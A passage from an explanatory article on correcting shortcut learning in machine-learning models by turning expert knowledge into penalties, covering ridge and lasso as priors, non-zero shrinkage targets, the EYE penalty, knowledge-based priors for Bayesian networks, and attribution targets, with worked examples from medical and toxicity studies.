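# Using expert knowledge as regularisation to correct shortcut learning

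## What is shortcut learning, and what can expert knowledge add that the data cannot?

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine-learning model predicts well on data like its training data by relying on a feature that stops being informative elsewhere. These models learn from labelled examples, such as X-ray images paired with a diagnosis. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to minimise a measure of error called the loss. A feature can lower the loss whether it accompanies the label because of the disease or because of how one hospital assigns patients to scanners. One remedy adds a second term to the loss that penalises some models more than others, and uses specialists' knowledge to decide which ones. Many examples come from medicine, since hospitals differ in equipment and routine and the field has long lists of established risk factors.

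### Shortcuts and hidden relations

A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but stops predicting it when conditions change. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a standard neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but guessed at random when the objects changed position, because it had learned location and ignored shape.

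Researchers use "shortcut" to mean slightly different things. Geirhos and colleagues use it for the decision rule. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses it for a model's use of a misleading correlation. Wang, Jabbour and colleagues, in *Learning Concept Credible Models for Mitigating Shortcuts*, use it for the feature itself. The last meaning is the most useful for discussing penalties, because a shortcut then exists in the data whether or not any model uses it. A model that relies on the shortcut has a *spurious dependence*.

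Scanner type is a typical shortcut. If patients who can barely walk tend to have their knees X-rayed on a mobile scanner, a model can predict the severity of arthritis from traces of the scanner in the image, and it will fail at a clinic with other equipment. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, found a similar problem in real hip X-rays. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). Their networks identified the scanner model with an AUC of 1.00 and fractures with an AUC of 0.78. When they matched test patients with and without fractures on traits such as age, pain and recent falls, the fracture AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched on hospital variables, including the scanner, it fell to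 0.52, no better than guessing.

The matching test is the evidence that the model relies on a shortcut. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that decoding the scanner from a model's internal representation does not prove that the model uses it. The fault is not inevitable. When Badgeley and colleagues ran the matching test on another group's hip-fracture model, its AUC stayed at 0.99, though they had fewer variables to match on.

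A model can also fail to learn a real relation, or learn it with the wrong sign, because the training data hide it, a problem called a *missing dependence*. Caruana, Lou and colleagues report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that models of death from pneumonia learned that asthma lowers the risk, because hospitals had sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024) describe the general mechanism in *The risks of risk assessment*. A model that ignores treatment estimates risk under whatever care the patients in the data received. They see the same weakness in QRISK3, a British calculator of ten-year cardiovascular risk. Its developers ignored statins that people started during follow-up, so the calculator can underestimate a person's untreated risk because similar people went on to take statins. Such a model may be quite accurate for the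 population it came from, but it goes wrong when a doctor uses it to decide who can do without treatment.

### Penalties and the beliefs behind them

*Regularisation* means adding a *penalty* to the training loss, a term that makes some models more costly than others. The plainest setting is linear regression, where the prediction is a weighted sum of the features and the weights, or coefficients, are the parameters. Write X for the table of features, y for the labels and θ for the list of coefficients. Ordinary least squares picks the θ that minimises the sum of squared errors, ‖y − Xθ‖². Ridge regression minimises

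‖y − Xθ‖² + λ‖θ‖²

where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared coefficients (the L2 penalty) and λ sets its strength. At λ = 0 this is least squares again; as λ grows, the coefficients move towards zero. The lasso uses the sum of absolute values instead (the L1 penalty). An L1 penalty pulls on a small coefficient as hard as on a large one, so it sets many coefficients exactly to zero, whereas the L2 pull fades as a coefficient shrinks.

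*Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) motivates ridge regression with the example of predicting a drug dose from thousands of genes in far fewer patients. Least squares then has no unique solution. Ridge always has one, and its estimates have some bias but vary less from sample to sample. Analysts usually choose the penalty weight λ by K-fold cross-validation. They split the data at random into K parts, typically five or ten. For each candidate λ, they train on all but one part and measure the error on the part left out, repeating this for every part. They keep the λ with the lowest average error.

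Penalties matter most where features nearly duplicate one another. Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*, studied superconductor data with 81 features, most of them different summary statistics of the same eight physical quantities. When features are this correlated, the weights can vary widely between training samples, and changing the strength of the penalty can change the pattern of weights while barely affecting accuracy. The penalty, rather than the fit to the data, then largely determines which of several near-duplicates get the weight.

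A penalty also has a reading in terms of belief. A *prior* is a probability distribution over a model's parameters that expresses what someone believes before seeing the data. Suppose the noise in the labels is Gaussian with variance σ², and the prior for each coefficient is Gaussian, centred at zero, with variance τ². By Bayes' theorem, the probability of θ given the data is proportional to the probability of the data given θ, times the prior probability of θ. Taking minus the logarithm turns the product into a sum, which, up to a constant, is

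‖y − Xθ‖² / 2σ² + ‖θ‖² / 2τ²

The most probable θ minimises this sum. Multiplying the sum by 2σ² leaves the minimum in the same place and gives the ridge loss, with λ = σ²/τ². The ridge estimate is therefore the most probable set of coefficients under a zero-centred Gaussian prior. With noise variance 1, someone who expects nearly all coefficients to lie between −1 and 1 (τ = 0.5) would set λ = 4, and someone who expects them to lie between −0.2 and 0.2 (τ = 0.1) would set λ = 100.

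The L1 penalty likewise corresponds to a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero, as *Robust regularized covariance matrix estimation* (2026) notes. In general, the penalty acts as the negative logarithm of a prior, so anyone who picks a penalty states a belief, even if they pick it for convenience. Langseth, Hellton and Hammer (2026), in *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction*, call the ridge belief a statement of ignorance. It treats every feature alike and carries no information about which effects will hold in another population. The ridge penalty pulls each coefficient towards zero, its *shrinkage target*, but the algebra works equally well with other targets. An *informative prior* has a centre or width that expresses knowledge about particular features.

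### Attributions

No single parameter in a deep network represents "the effect of age", so a belief about age can't be applied to one coefficient. It can instead constrain an *attribution*, a number for how much a feature contributed to a prediction, computed by a stated method. The simplest attribution is the input gradient, the rate at which the model's output changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) explain it by starting from a linear model, whose gradient is its weights. For a deep network, the gradient at a given input gives the weights of a linear model that approximates the network only near that input.

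The definition includes the method because different methods can rank features differently. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) also defines a variant that multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. For the model 2A + 3B at A = 5 and B = 1, the gradients are 2 for A and 3 for B, so B looks more important. With the variant, the scores are 10 and 3, so A looks more important. Anyone specifying how much a model should rely on a feature has to say which measure they mean.

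### A model with three features

Wang and colleagues use a small example to motivate their penalty. The label is the sum of two features, Y = C + U. C is a known feature, such as the signs of arthritis that radiologists look for. U is an unknown feature that matters just as much. The third input, S, is a shortcut such as scanner type. S does not contribute to Y, but it always equals C in the training data.

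Because S = C in training, the first and last terms of the predictor (1 − t)C + U + tS add up to C, and the prediction is exactly right for any number t. Least squares therefore does not determine t. With a ridge penalty, the sum of squared coefficients, (1 − t)² + 1 + t², is smallest at t = 0.5, so the minimum-norm solution divides the weight equally between the real feature and the shortcut. A lasso penalty leaves t undetermined between 0 and 1, because the absolute values of the coefficients add up to 2 for every t in that range.

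Once S stops tracking C, the prediction differs from Y by t(S − C). The table gives the resulting mean squared error when C, S and U each have mean 0 and variance 1 and U is uncorrelated with C. Always guessing the average of Y would give a mean squared error of 2.

| t | Input gradients for C, S, U | Sum of squared coefficients | Error in training | Error if S is unrelated to C | Error if S = −C |
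|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

At t = 1 the model depends spuriously on S and lacks the dependence on C that it should have, so when S is unrelated to C it does no better than guessing the average. We can determine t from the gradients but not from the training error. Ridge, the textbook default, selects t = 0.5 over the correct answer because the correct answer has larger coefficients.

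The predictors in the example fit the data equally well, but real cases need not be like this. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two situations. In the first, many predictors do equally well on held-out data, and an arbitrary choice such as the random seed decides which one training returns. In the second, the shortcut improves the fit, as with a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions, which can carry information that the rest of the image lacks. A penalty that steers a model away from a shortcut doesn't reduce accuracy on the training population in the first situation, but reduces it somewhat in the second.

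### Why more of the same data does not help

The *source population* is the one the training data come from, and the *target population* is the one on which people will use the model. Langseth and colleagues describe the difficulty as one of identification, meaning that a larger sample would not remove it. With enough data, fitting recovers the coefficients that are best for the source. Some of the relations they capture also hold in the target and others are peculiar to the source, but the sample contains no data from the target, so no method that uses only the sample can tell which are which. Cross-validation has the same limitation, because each held-out part is another draw from the source. In the three-feature example, S equals C in every fold, so every t gets a perfect score.

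Shortcut learning also occurs on a large scale in chest X-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) pooled images from two hospital systems. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of images from one system and 1.2% from the other, so ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on the pooled images reached an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from the same two systems, but 0.815 at a third. Other differences between the hospitals could explain part of that drop, so they also built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each site. A tenfold difference in prevalence between the two sites raised the AUC on held-out images from those sites, but not at the third.

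*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves that data pooled from different environments, such as two hospitals, cannot by themselves show which features are stable, meaning that they agree with the label equally often in each environment. Suppose the data come equally from two environments, and overall one yes-or-no feature agrees with the label 75% of the time and another 85%. The first feature could be stable at 75% while the second varies between 80% and 90%, or the second could be stable at 85% while the first varies between 80% and 70%. The pooled data have exactly the same distribution in both cases, so nothing computed from them can show which feature to trust. The paper's theorem shows that any such pooled distribution could also have come from another process with different stable features.

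The pooled sample cannot show which feature is stable, so that information has to come from outside it. One candidate is knowing which environment each example came from. Lin and colleagues tested this on two datasets of coloured digits, with shape as the stable feature in the first and colour in the second. A method that inferred the environments scored 67% on new conditions in the first dataset and 18% in the second, because its built-in assumptions happened to suit only the first. Invariant risk minimisation, which looks for relations that stay constant across environments, scored 66% and 85% when given the true environment labels.

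However, data from several environments help only if the shortcut's link to the label varies among them. If S equals C at every hospital in the sample, knowing which hospital each image came from does not help distinguish the two. Expert knowledge does not need that variation. A radiologist can say that bone spurs bear on arthritis and that the make of the scanner does not, even if the two are perfectly correlated in the images on file. Langseth and colleagues list established theory, an understanding of mechanism, earlier studies on other populations and practitioners' judgement as sources of such knowledge. But the radiologist could be mistaken, and in the three-feature example a model built on the opposite advice, with t = 1, would also fit the training data perfectly.

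## How is published knowledge turned into a prior on a model's coefficients?

Before a radiologist's remark about bone spurs and scanners can be used in a training loss, someone has to turn it into numbers in a penalty. Those numbers depend on how much the expert is willing to claim. At a minimum, the expert can name the features that matter. An expert who knows more can add the direction of each effect, then its size, and finally a range in which the size probably lies.

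### From names to ranges

*Penalised regression with multiple sources of prior effects* (Rauschenberger, Landoulsi and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes prior weights, which give only the importance of each feature, from prior effects, which also give its direction. A model can use prior weights by penalising the coefficients of more important features less, while still estimating every coefficient's sign from the data. Someone who knows the direction can also impose it, for example by ruling out a negative coefficient for age in a model of mortality.

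Coefficient sizes are harder to reuse, because the earlier study may have measured a slightly different outcome, or used another instrument or another kind of patient. Rauschenberger and colleagues adjust published coefficients to the new data in one of two ways. The first keeps each sign, raises the absolute values to a common power and multiplies them by a common factor, so only the power and the factor have to be estimated from the new data. With a power of 2, published effects of 0.1 and 0.5 differ 25-fold instead of fivefold, which suits an outcome that depends mainly on strong effects. The second keeps only the signs and the order of the published coefficients and estimates the sizes from the new data. In simulations, the first did slightly better when old and new effects followed a smooth relation, while the second did much better when they did not, for instance when only the positive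 effects carried over.

Medical papers usually express certainty as a 95% interval around an odds ratio. The odds of an outcome are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and an odds ratio of 2 means that a feature doubles them. A coefficient in logistic regression, the standard linear model for yes-or-no outcomes, is the logarithm of an odds ratio. A Gaussian distribution has 95% of its mass within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre, so the logarithms of an interval's limits can be converted into a prior variance. *To tune or not to tune* (2021) describes how Sullivan and Greenland did this for a setting in which they thought odds ratios between 0.25 and 4 were plausible. The logarithms run from −1.39 to 1.39, which gives a standard deviation of 0.71 and a variance of 1/2. This prior is centred at zero, so it treats very large effects as unlikely without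 favouring either direction. An analyst who does not want to think about each feature can use a range from 1/16 to 16, which gives a variance of 2, and still get steadier estimates than with no prior.

A published result can also set a prior's centre. *Association between Frequency of Chromosomal Aberrations and Cancer Risk* took its priors from pooled data on 22,358 people in 11 countries. Compared with people who had few chromosomal aberrations, those in the middle third had an odds ratio for cancer of 1.3 (95% interval 1.07 to 1.60), and those in the top third had one of 1.4 (1.16 to 1.72). On the log scale, these results give Gaussian priors centred at 0.26 and 0.34, each with a standard deviation of about 0.10. Each prior penalises a given departure from its centre nearly fifty times as strongly as the prior with variance 1/2.

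### A Gaussian prior with a non-zero target

Langseth and colleagues write claims of all these strengths as one penalised loss:

loss + (λ/2)(θ − μ)ᵀP(θ − μ)

Here θ and λ have the same meaning as in ridge regression, μ is the list of shrinkage targets, and P is a matrix that expresses how certain those targets are. Setting μ to zero and P to the identity matrix gives ridge regression. Keeping μ at zero but giving some features larger variances marks them as important without specifying whether their effects are positive or negative. The penalty excludes the intercept because it reflects how common the outcome is rather than beliefs about the features.

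| Choice of P | What the prior states | Numbers needed for p features | For 20 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | A target for each coefficient, all equally firm | p | 20 |
| Diagonal, with entries 1/σ² | Also how sure the expert is of each target | 2p | 40 |
| Inverse of a full covariance matrix | Also which beliefs stand or fall together | p + p(p + 1)/2 | 230 |

The full covariance is useful when an expert knows the combined effect of several features better than their separate effects. For example, a cardiologist may be confident about the combined effect of the upper and lower blood-pressure readings but unsure how to divide it between them. A prior with variance 1 for each coefficient and covariance −0.9 expresses this. The quadratic term is 5 if both coefficients are 0.5 above their targets, but 0.26 if one is 0.5 above and the other 0.5 below.

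If several experts each give a complete list of coefficients, Langseth and colleagues take the average as μ and estimate the variances and covariances from the experts' disagreement. When every expert gives the same number for a coefficient, the estimated variance is zero and the penalty weight is infinite. They add a tiny constant to the variance, which makes the weight finite but still large enough to fix the coefficient at its target regardless of the data.

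For squared-error loss with P equal to the identity, van Wieringen and Binder (2020), in *Transfer learning of regression models from a sequence of datasets*, give the solution in closed form. With the penalty written as λ‖θ − μ‖², it is

θ̂ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹(Xᵀy + λμ)

With a single feature, the penalised coefficient is a weighted average of the least-squares estimate and the target. Suppose the squared values of the feature add up to 100, λ is also 100, and least squares gives 0.2. Ridge regression halves the coefficient to 0.1, while the same penalty with a target of 0.8 raises it to 0.5. Langseth and colleagues remark that "shrinkage" is then the wrong word for the change in the coefficient's size, although its variation from sample to sample still shrinks. Correcting a missing dependence requires a penalty that can enlarge a coefficient, since ridge would only make a weak estimate weaker.

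Van Wieringen and Binder also interpret the procedure as starting from the expert's model and using the data to correct it. They substitute γ = θ − μ, which turns the problem into ordinary ridge regression on y − Xμ, the part of the labels that the prior knowledge leaves unexplained.

In the three-feature example, C and S are identical in the training data, and their weights must add up to 1 for a perfect fit. If the targets are 1 for C and 0 for S, a penalty of any strength gives the correct answer. If the expert underestimates C and sets its target at 0.6, a weak penalty gives the perfectly fitting weights closest to the targets. The missing 0.4 is split evenly, so C gets 0.8 and S gets 0.2. Most of this error disappears if the expert is more certain about S than about C. With a prior standard deviation of 0.5 for C and 0.1 for S, the weight on S falls to about 0.02. Being sure that the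 scanner has no effect of its own can therefore matter more than knowing the exact effect of the disease.

New data correct some mistakes in the target but not others. Van Wieringen and Binder designed their estimator for data that arrive in batches, with each fit serving as the target for the next. They prove that the first target's influence on the expected estimate fades if the true coefficients stay the same. In the simplest case, with uncorrelated features on a suitable scale and λ = 1, each batch halves the error that came from the first target. This does not hold for combinations of features that do not vary in any batch. If S always equals C, the difference between them is one such combination, so new data never change the split of weight that the first target implies, even if it is wrong.

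Someone must also choose λ, the strength of the prior. Sullivan and Greenland set it from the plausible range before fitting the model. Langseth and colleagues prefer to take only μ and P from the experts and choose λ by cross-validation, because people judge comparisons, such as which of two effects is larger, more reliably than absolute sizes or interval widths. Cross-validation can suppress a misleading prior by shrinking λ towards zero. But it uses only data from the source population, so it may also suppress a prior that would have helped elsewhere.

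### Published effects and model coefficients

The values for μ come from published effects, with a change of units where the model uses standardised features. The main difficulty is that a published effect and a coefficient often measure different things. Many papers report a *marginal* effect, which is the association between one feature and the outcome, ignoring the other features. A coefficient in a model with several features is a *partial* effect, which is the association when the other features stay fixed.

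In a linear model with two standardised features whose correlation is ρ, the marginal effect of the first is θ₁ + ρθ₂. If θ₁ = −0.2, θ₂ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the marginal effect is +0.3, so a prior copied from it would have the wrong sign. For this reason, Rauschenberger and colleagues do not use each feature's correlation with the outcome to assign signs to prior weights. The danger is greatest with shortcuts. In the three-feature example, S and C both have a marginal effect of 1 in the training population, but the correct coefficient of S is 0. A paper could accurately report the association between scanner type and arthritis at such a hospital, and a prior based on it would still direct the model to the shortcut.

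Debray, Koffijberg and colleagues (2012), in *Incorporating published univariable associations in diagnostic and prognostic modeling*, improve a correction that Greenland and Steyerberg had proposed earlier. The idea is to fit the local data twice, once with the feature alone and once with all the features, and add the change in its coefficient to the published marginal effect:

adapted effect = published marginal effect + (local partial effect − local marginal effect)

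They applied it to deaths after planned surgery on the abdominal aorta. Their own data covered 238 patients, of whom 18 died, while 15 published studies covered 15,821 patients and 1,153 deaths. In the published studies, a history of heart attack had a pooled marginal log-odds of 1.02, an odds ratio of about 2.8. In their own data, its coefficient fell by 0.76 when the other predictors entered the model. Subtracting 0.76 from 1.02 gives an adapted value of 0.26, an odds ratio of 1.3. Two refined versions of the method give 0.33 and 0.35. The published 1.02 would therefore have been three or four times too high as a shrinkage target. The coefficient for female sex barely changed, from about 0.35 to between 0.36 and 0.39, so the same reduction can't be applied to every feature.

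Partial and marginal effects can differ even when the features are uncorrelated. In a logistic simulation by Debray and colleagues with two independent predictors, the first had a partial effect of 1.45 and a marginal effect of 1.25. In the same simulations, adding published studies with the best version of the correction reduced the coefficient's mean squared error from 0.613 to 0.065 with 100 local patients, and from 0.028 to 0.013 with 1,000. The study did not test whether predictions also improved.

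The correction is awkward for shortcut learning because it depends on the local data. It assumes that the local and published patients come from the same population, and it takes the relation between marginal and partial effects from the local sample, whose correlations the analyst distrusts. If S equals C in that sample, the data do not determine the partial effects that the formula needs. Debray and colleagues add that strongly conflicting studies remain hard to use, and that pooling published results may be unwise if journals have favoured striking findings. Published partial effects would not need converting, but they do not transfer directly either, because studies adjust for different sets of predictors.

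### A penalty that needs only a list

*Learning Credible Models* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2018) proposes a penalty, expert yielded estimates (EYE), that needs only a list of known features, not the sizes or directions of their coefficients. The later paper that supplied the three-feature example applies the same penalty to concepts that a network has learned.

Wang and colleagues show why putting an L2 penalty on the listed features and an L1 penalty on the rest does not reliably favour the listed ones. Suppose the penalty is half the squared weight on a listed feature, C, plus the absolute weight on an unlisted one, S. Increasing C's weight raises the penalty at a rate equal to that weight, while increasing S's weight raises it at a constant rate of 1. The penalty therefore favours increasing C's weight only until that weight reaches 1. If the weights have to add up to 3, C gets 1 and S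 gets 2. A smaller λ weakens the penalty and allows larger weights, so it can reverse the preference that the expert meant to express.

EYE combines the two norms so that the preference does not depend on the size of the weights. Let a be the sum of the absolute weights on the unlisted features, and b² the sum of the squared weights on the listed ones. The penalty is

EYE = a + √(a² + b²)

Doubling every weight doubles the penalty. The table compares it with the standard penalties when C is on the list, S is not, and their weights add up to 1.

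| Weight on C | Weight on S | L1 | Squared L2 (ridge) | EYE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.21 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Of the three penalties, only EYE puts all the weight on C. For least squares, Wang and colleagues prove more generally that if a listed and an unlisted feature are identical in the data, the best solution gives the unlisted one exactly zero weight, because moving its weight to the listed feature lowers the penalty without changing any prediction. Two identical listed features get equal weights. Among identical unlisted features, the penalty behaves like the lasso.

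They deliberately made the preference slight. When the model has only C and S and all the weight is on C, adding a little weight to either feature increases the penalty by the same amount. The list then does little more than decide between features that predict equally well, and if S predicts the training labels better than C, some weight goes to S. The preference grows when other unlisted features carry weight. With a weight of 1 on both C and U, the unknown feature, adding a little more weight increases the penalty by 0.71 per unit on C and 1.71 per unit on any unlisted feature. The higher rate applies to U too, since the penalty doesn't distinguish an undiscovered cause from a shortcut. U still keeps some weight because no other feature can replace it, but the penalty shrinks that weight.

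### Tests on hospital records

Wang and colleagues tested EYE on predicting *Clostridium difficile*, a bowel infection that patients catch in hospital. The data covered 143,602 adult admissions to a large US hospital between 2010 and 2015, of which about 1.1% had a positive laboratory test. The model estimated each patient's risk daily from 4,739 yes-or-no variables drawn from the health record. Infectious-disease experts used the literature to identify 264 of these as known risk factors. The researchers trained the model on the first five years of data and tested it on the last.

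To measure agreement with the experts, they ranked the variables by the size of their weights and computed the average precision, which is 1 if all the listed variables come first. The table gives the main results and those of a second task discussed below.

| Model | Infection: agreement | Infection: AUC | Death in intensive care: agreement | Death in intensive care: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EYE with the experts' list | 0.204 | 0.753 | 0.671 | 0.815 |
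| Weighted lasso with the experts' list | 0.033 | 0.764 | 0.300 | 0.810 |
| Ordinary lasso | 0.032 | 0.760 | 0.131 | 0.823 |
| Experts' features alone | 1 | 0.598 | 1 | 0.754 |
| EYE with a randomly permuted list | 0.031 | 0.748 | 0.589 | 0.792 |

On the infection task, EYE scored about six times as high on agreement with the experts as the next-best method, the weighted lasso, which uses the same list to set a separate L1 penalty for each group of features. The direction of this result is clearer than its size, because a random ordering would normally score about 0.056, the listed variables' share of the total, which makes scores near 0.03 oddly low. EYE lost about 0.01 in AUC, some of which may come from the selection rule, since the researchers picked the sparsest model among those not significantly worse than the best on validation data.

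The model that used only the experts' 264 features had an AUC of only 0.598. Most of the usable signal at this hospital lay in variables the experts had not listed. Some of these could be real causes and others shortcuts, and an AUC from the same hospital does not distinguish them. That is a good reason to penalise unlisted variables rather than delete them all.

The permuted list is a placebo prior, with the same form as the real one but scrambled content. Using it reduced the agreement to 0.031 but lowered the AUC only from 0.753 to 0.748. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that a wrong prior does little harm. It also means that the correct prior did little for accuracy at that hospital. They suggest that models built on established risk factors may lose less accuracy when correlations change, but they did not test any model at another hospital.

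The second task was to predict death in hospital from the first two days of intensive care, using 4,000 patients and 130 features. The known features were age and the 15 variables of an established severity score. The permuted list scored well on both measures, with an agreement of 0.589 and an AUC of 0.792. The researchers suspect that the listed and unlisted features are so highly correlated that either group predicts well. That explains the AUC but does not obviously explain the agreement, because a list of random features should move weight away from the experts' choices when the two groups are interchangeable. The paper reports only one permuted-list result per task, with no spread over repeated shuffles, so chance could also have played a part.

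Wang and colleagues also tried to simulate experts who are wrong, using 100 runs. EYE came closest to the intended pattern of weights, and the methods' AUCs were nearly equal. The simulated errors were mild, however. Experts could list features from a group that had almost no effect, but whenever a group contained listed features, those features carried all of its true effect, so no expert picked the shortcut over the real cause.

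### Priors for weights that have no meaning of their own

These methods need coefficients that correspond to individual features. Dash, Chitlangia and colleagues (2021) sort the ways of giving knowledge to deep networks into changes to the input data, the loss, and the model's structure or parameters in *A Review of Some Techniques for Inclusion of Domain-Knowledge*. A prior on the parameters is hard to set because no expert can say what an individual weight in a deep network should be.

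In *Bayesian Neural Networks with Domain Knowledge Priors*, Sam, Pukdee and colleagues (2024) start instead from how a network should behave. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, and it predicts by averaging over many networks drawn from that distribution. They write the knowledge as a loss φ, which is zero when a network behaves as it should on a given input and positive otherwise. To make an image classifier ignore the background, φ is the squared gradient of the output with respect to the background pixels. For a double pendulum with friction, φ is any increase in total energy that the network predicts. A third φ encodes the clinical rule that a patient should be treated for low blood pressure if lactate is high and bicarbonate low, or if three signs of kidney trouble occur together.

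The method then turns φ into a prior over the weights. It starts with the usual zero-centred Gaussian on every weight and a set of unlabelled inputs, and treats the knowledge as an observation that φ is zero on those inputs, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation τ. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a set of weights is then proportional to its usual prior probability times exp(−Σφ²/2τ²), so networks that violate the knowledge become improbable. A small τ makes the knowledge strict, and a very large one returns the usual prior. The exact distribution is too complicated to compute, so Sam and colleagues approximate it with a Gaussian and use that as the prior when they train on labelled data.

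The resulting penalty has the same quadratic form as the one for linear models, with a target μ and a certainty matrix P, but the computer calculates both from the behaviour the expert described. Restricting the covariance to a few free directions keeps P manageable for a network with many weights.

| Task | Performance, usual prior | Performance, knowledge prior | φ, usual prior | φ, knowledge prior |
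|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with a misleading background patch | 76.4% correct | 78.2% correct | 1.06 | 0.44 |
| Treatment of low blood pressure | AUC 0.6981 | AUC 0.6983 | 0.1624 | 0.1619 |
| Double pendulum | Error 0.0036 | Error 0.0041 | 0.032 | 0.0025 |

The digits task contains a deliberate shortcut, a patch whose link to the label changes between training and test. The prior more than halved the network's sensitivity to the background, but accuracy rose by less than two percentage points. The clinical rule changed almost nothing because, according to Sam and colleagues, ordinary training on the labels already pushes the network in the same direction. On the pendulum task, the network had 18,000 labelled examples and could predict well without physics knowledge. Adding that knowledge made its predictions much more consistent with the energy law. Average accuracy fell slightly, but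 by no more than the measurement uncertainty.

A prior of this kind works for only one network design, because other designs have different weights. Sam and colleagues transfer it to a new design by training a second prior so that networks sampled from it give similar outputs, on average, to networks sampled from the first. On the digits, networks drawn from a transferred prior had an average φ of 0.0015, compared with 0.50 for a larger network's usual prior. A hospital could share such a prior without sharing the clinical thresholds behind it. If nobody needs a reusable prior or a measure of uncertainty, it is simpler to add φ directly to the training loss as a penalty on the network's behaviour.

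## How is knowledge turned into a target for a model's attributions?

A penalty on a network's behaviour can act on its attributions. If a radiologist says that the scanner should contribute nothing to a prediction, the target for the scanner's attribution is zero. This target isn't tied to particular weights, because a gradient-based attribution method gives the same scores to two networks that compute the same function, even if their weights are quite different.

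The general loss is

prediction loss + λ × D(Φ, what the knowledge requires of Φ)

Φ is the table of attributions, with a row for each training example and a column for each feature. D measures how far the attributions are from what the knowledge requires. Each training step calculates the predictions and their attributions, then adjusts the parameters to lower the whole sum. This requires differentiating the attributions with respect to the parameters, which is one reason most of these methods build attributions from gradients. In a linear model, the input gradients are the coefficients θ, so a squared distance between gradients and targets μ is the familiar penalty ‖θ − μ‖².

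### A fixed number for each feature

Plain gradients can mislead where a model's output has levelled off. Suppose the output rises with x until x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although the feature has raised the output from 0 to 1. *Integrated gradients* avoids this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input x′, which is meant to carry no information, to the actual input x:

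IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here f is the model and α is the position along the path. With a baseline of 0, the gradient in the example is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The attributions of all features sum to the difference between the outputs at x and x′, a property called completeness.

Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, used integrated gradients to correct a classifier of toxic comments. An ordinary network gave "I am gay" a 91.5% probability of being toxic and "I am straight" 8.5%, because it had learned a correlation between identity words and toxic labels in its training data. Liu and Avci added the penalty Σ(aᵢ − tᵢ)², where aᵢ is the attribution of the i-th word and tᵢ is its target. The target was 0 for identity words. For every other word,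 it was the word's own current attribution, so only identity words contributed to the penalty.

They trained on 95,692 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. They tested separately on held-out comments and on artificial sentences built from templates such as "Being … is wonderful" and "I hate …", where the identity word has no bearing on the label. The last column of the table shows the absolute difference between each identity word's false-positive rate and the overall rate, summed over all identity words.

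| Training method | Accuracy on Wikipedia comments | AUC on template sentences | Gap in false-positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.5% | 0.885 | 2.77 |
| Extra weight on comments with identity words | 95.7% | 0.850 | 2.90 |
| One symbol in place of every identity word | 93.9% | 0.930 | 0.00 |
| Attribution target of 0 for identity words | 95.8% | 0.952 | 0.01 |

With the penalty, the two example sentences had toxicity probabilities of 14.1% and 14.4%. Replacing the identity words with one symbol closed the gap just as well but lowered accuracy by 1.6 points, perhaps because it also discarded useful information. Liu and Avci concede that their classifier ignores an identity word even when someone uses it as an insult, and that the templates may reflect the biases of the people who wrote them. Training took 1 minute without the penalty, 30 minutes with it when the method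 averaged over 50 points on each path, and 6 minutes with 10 points.

They also used the penalty to strengthen the network's dependence on certain words. When they kept only a small part of the training data, they gave a list of toxic words a target attribution of 1. With 5% of the data, the average attribution of "moron" rose from 0.002 to 0.462, and the network was much more accurate than one trained without the penalty. This advantage shrank as the training data grew, because a network without the penalty also learned these words. But when data were scarcest, a simple rule that flagged any comment containing a listed word beat both networks.

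The target of 1 pushes a word's attribution in the right direction, but it is hard to defend as the value the attribution should literally have. The classifier outputs a probability, so by completeness a comment's attributions add up to at most 1. If a comment contains two listed words, both can reach the target only if other words have negative attributions. Experts also seldom know the right attribution for a word, and it may depend on the rest of the comment.

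### Relations between attributions

*Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (Erion, Janizek and colleagues, 2019) uses penalties that specify how the attributions of different features should relate to one another, so nobody has to preset a value for any feature.

They first needed a cheaper attribution method. Integrated gradients takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations for each input, and it depends on the choice of baseline. If the baseline is a black image, every black pixel has an attribution of zero, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. *Expected gradients* replaces the single baseline with random examples from the training data and the integral with an average over random positions on the path:

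EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ]

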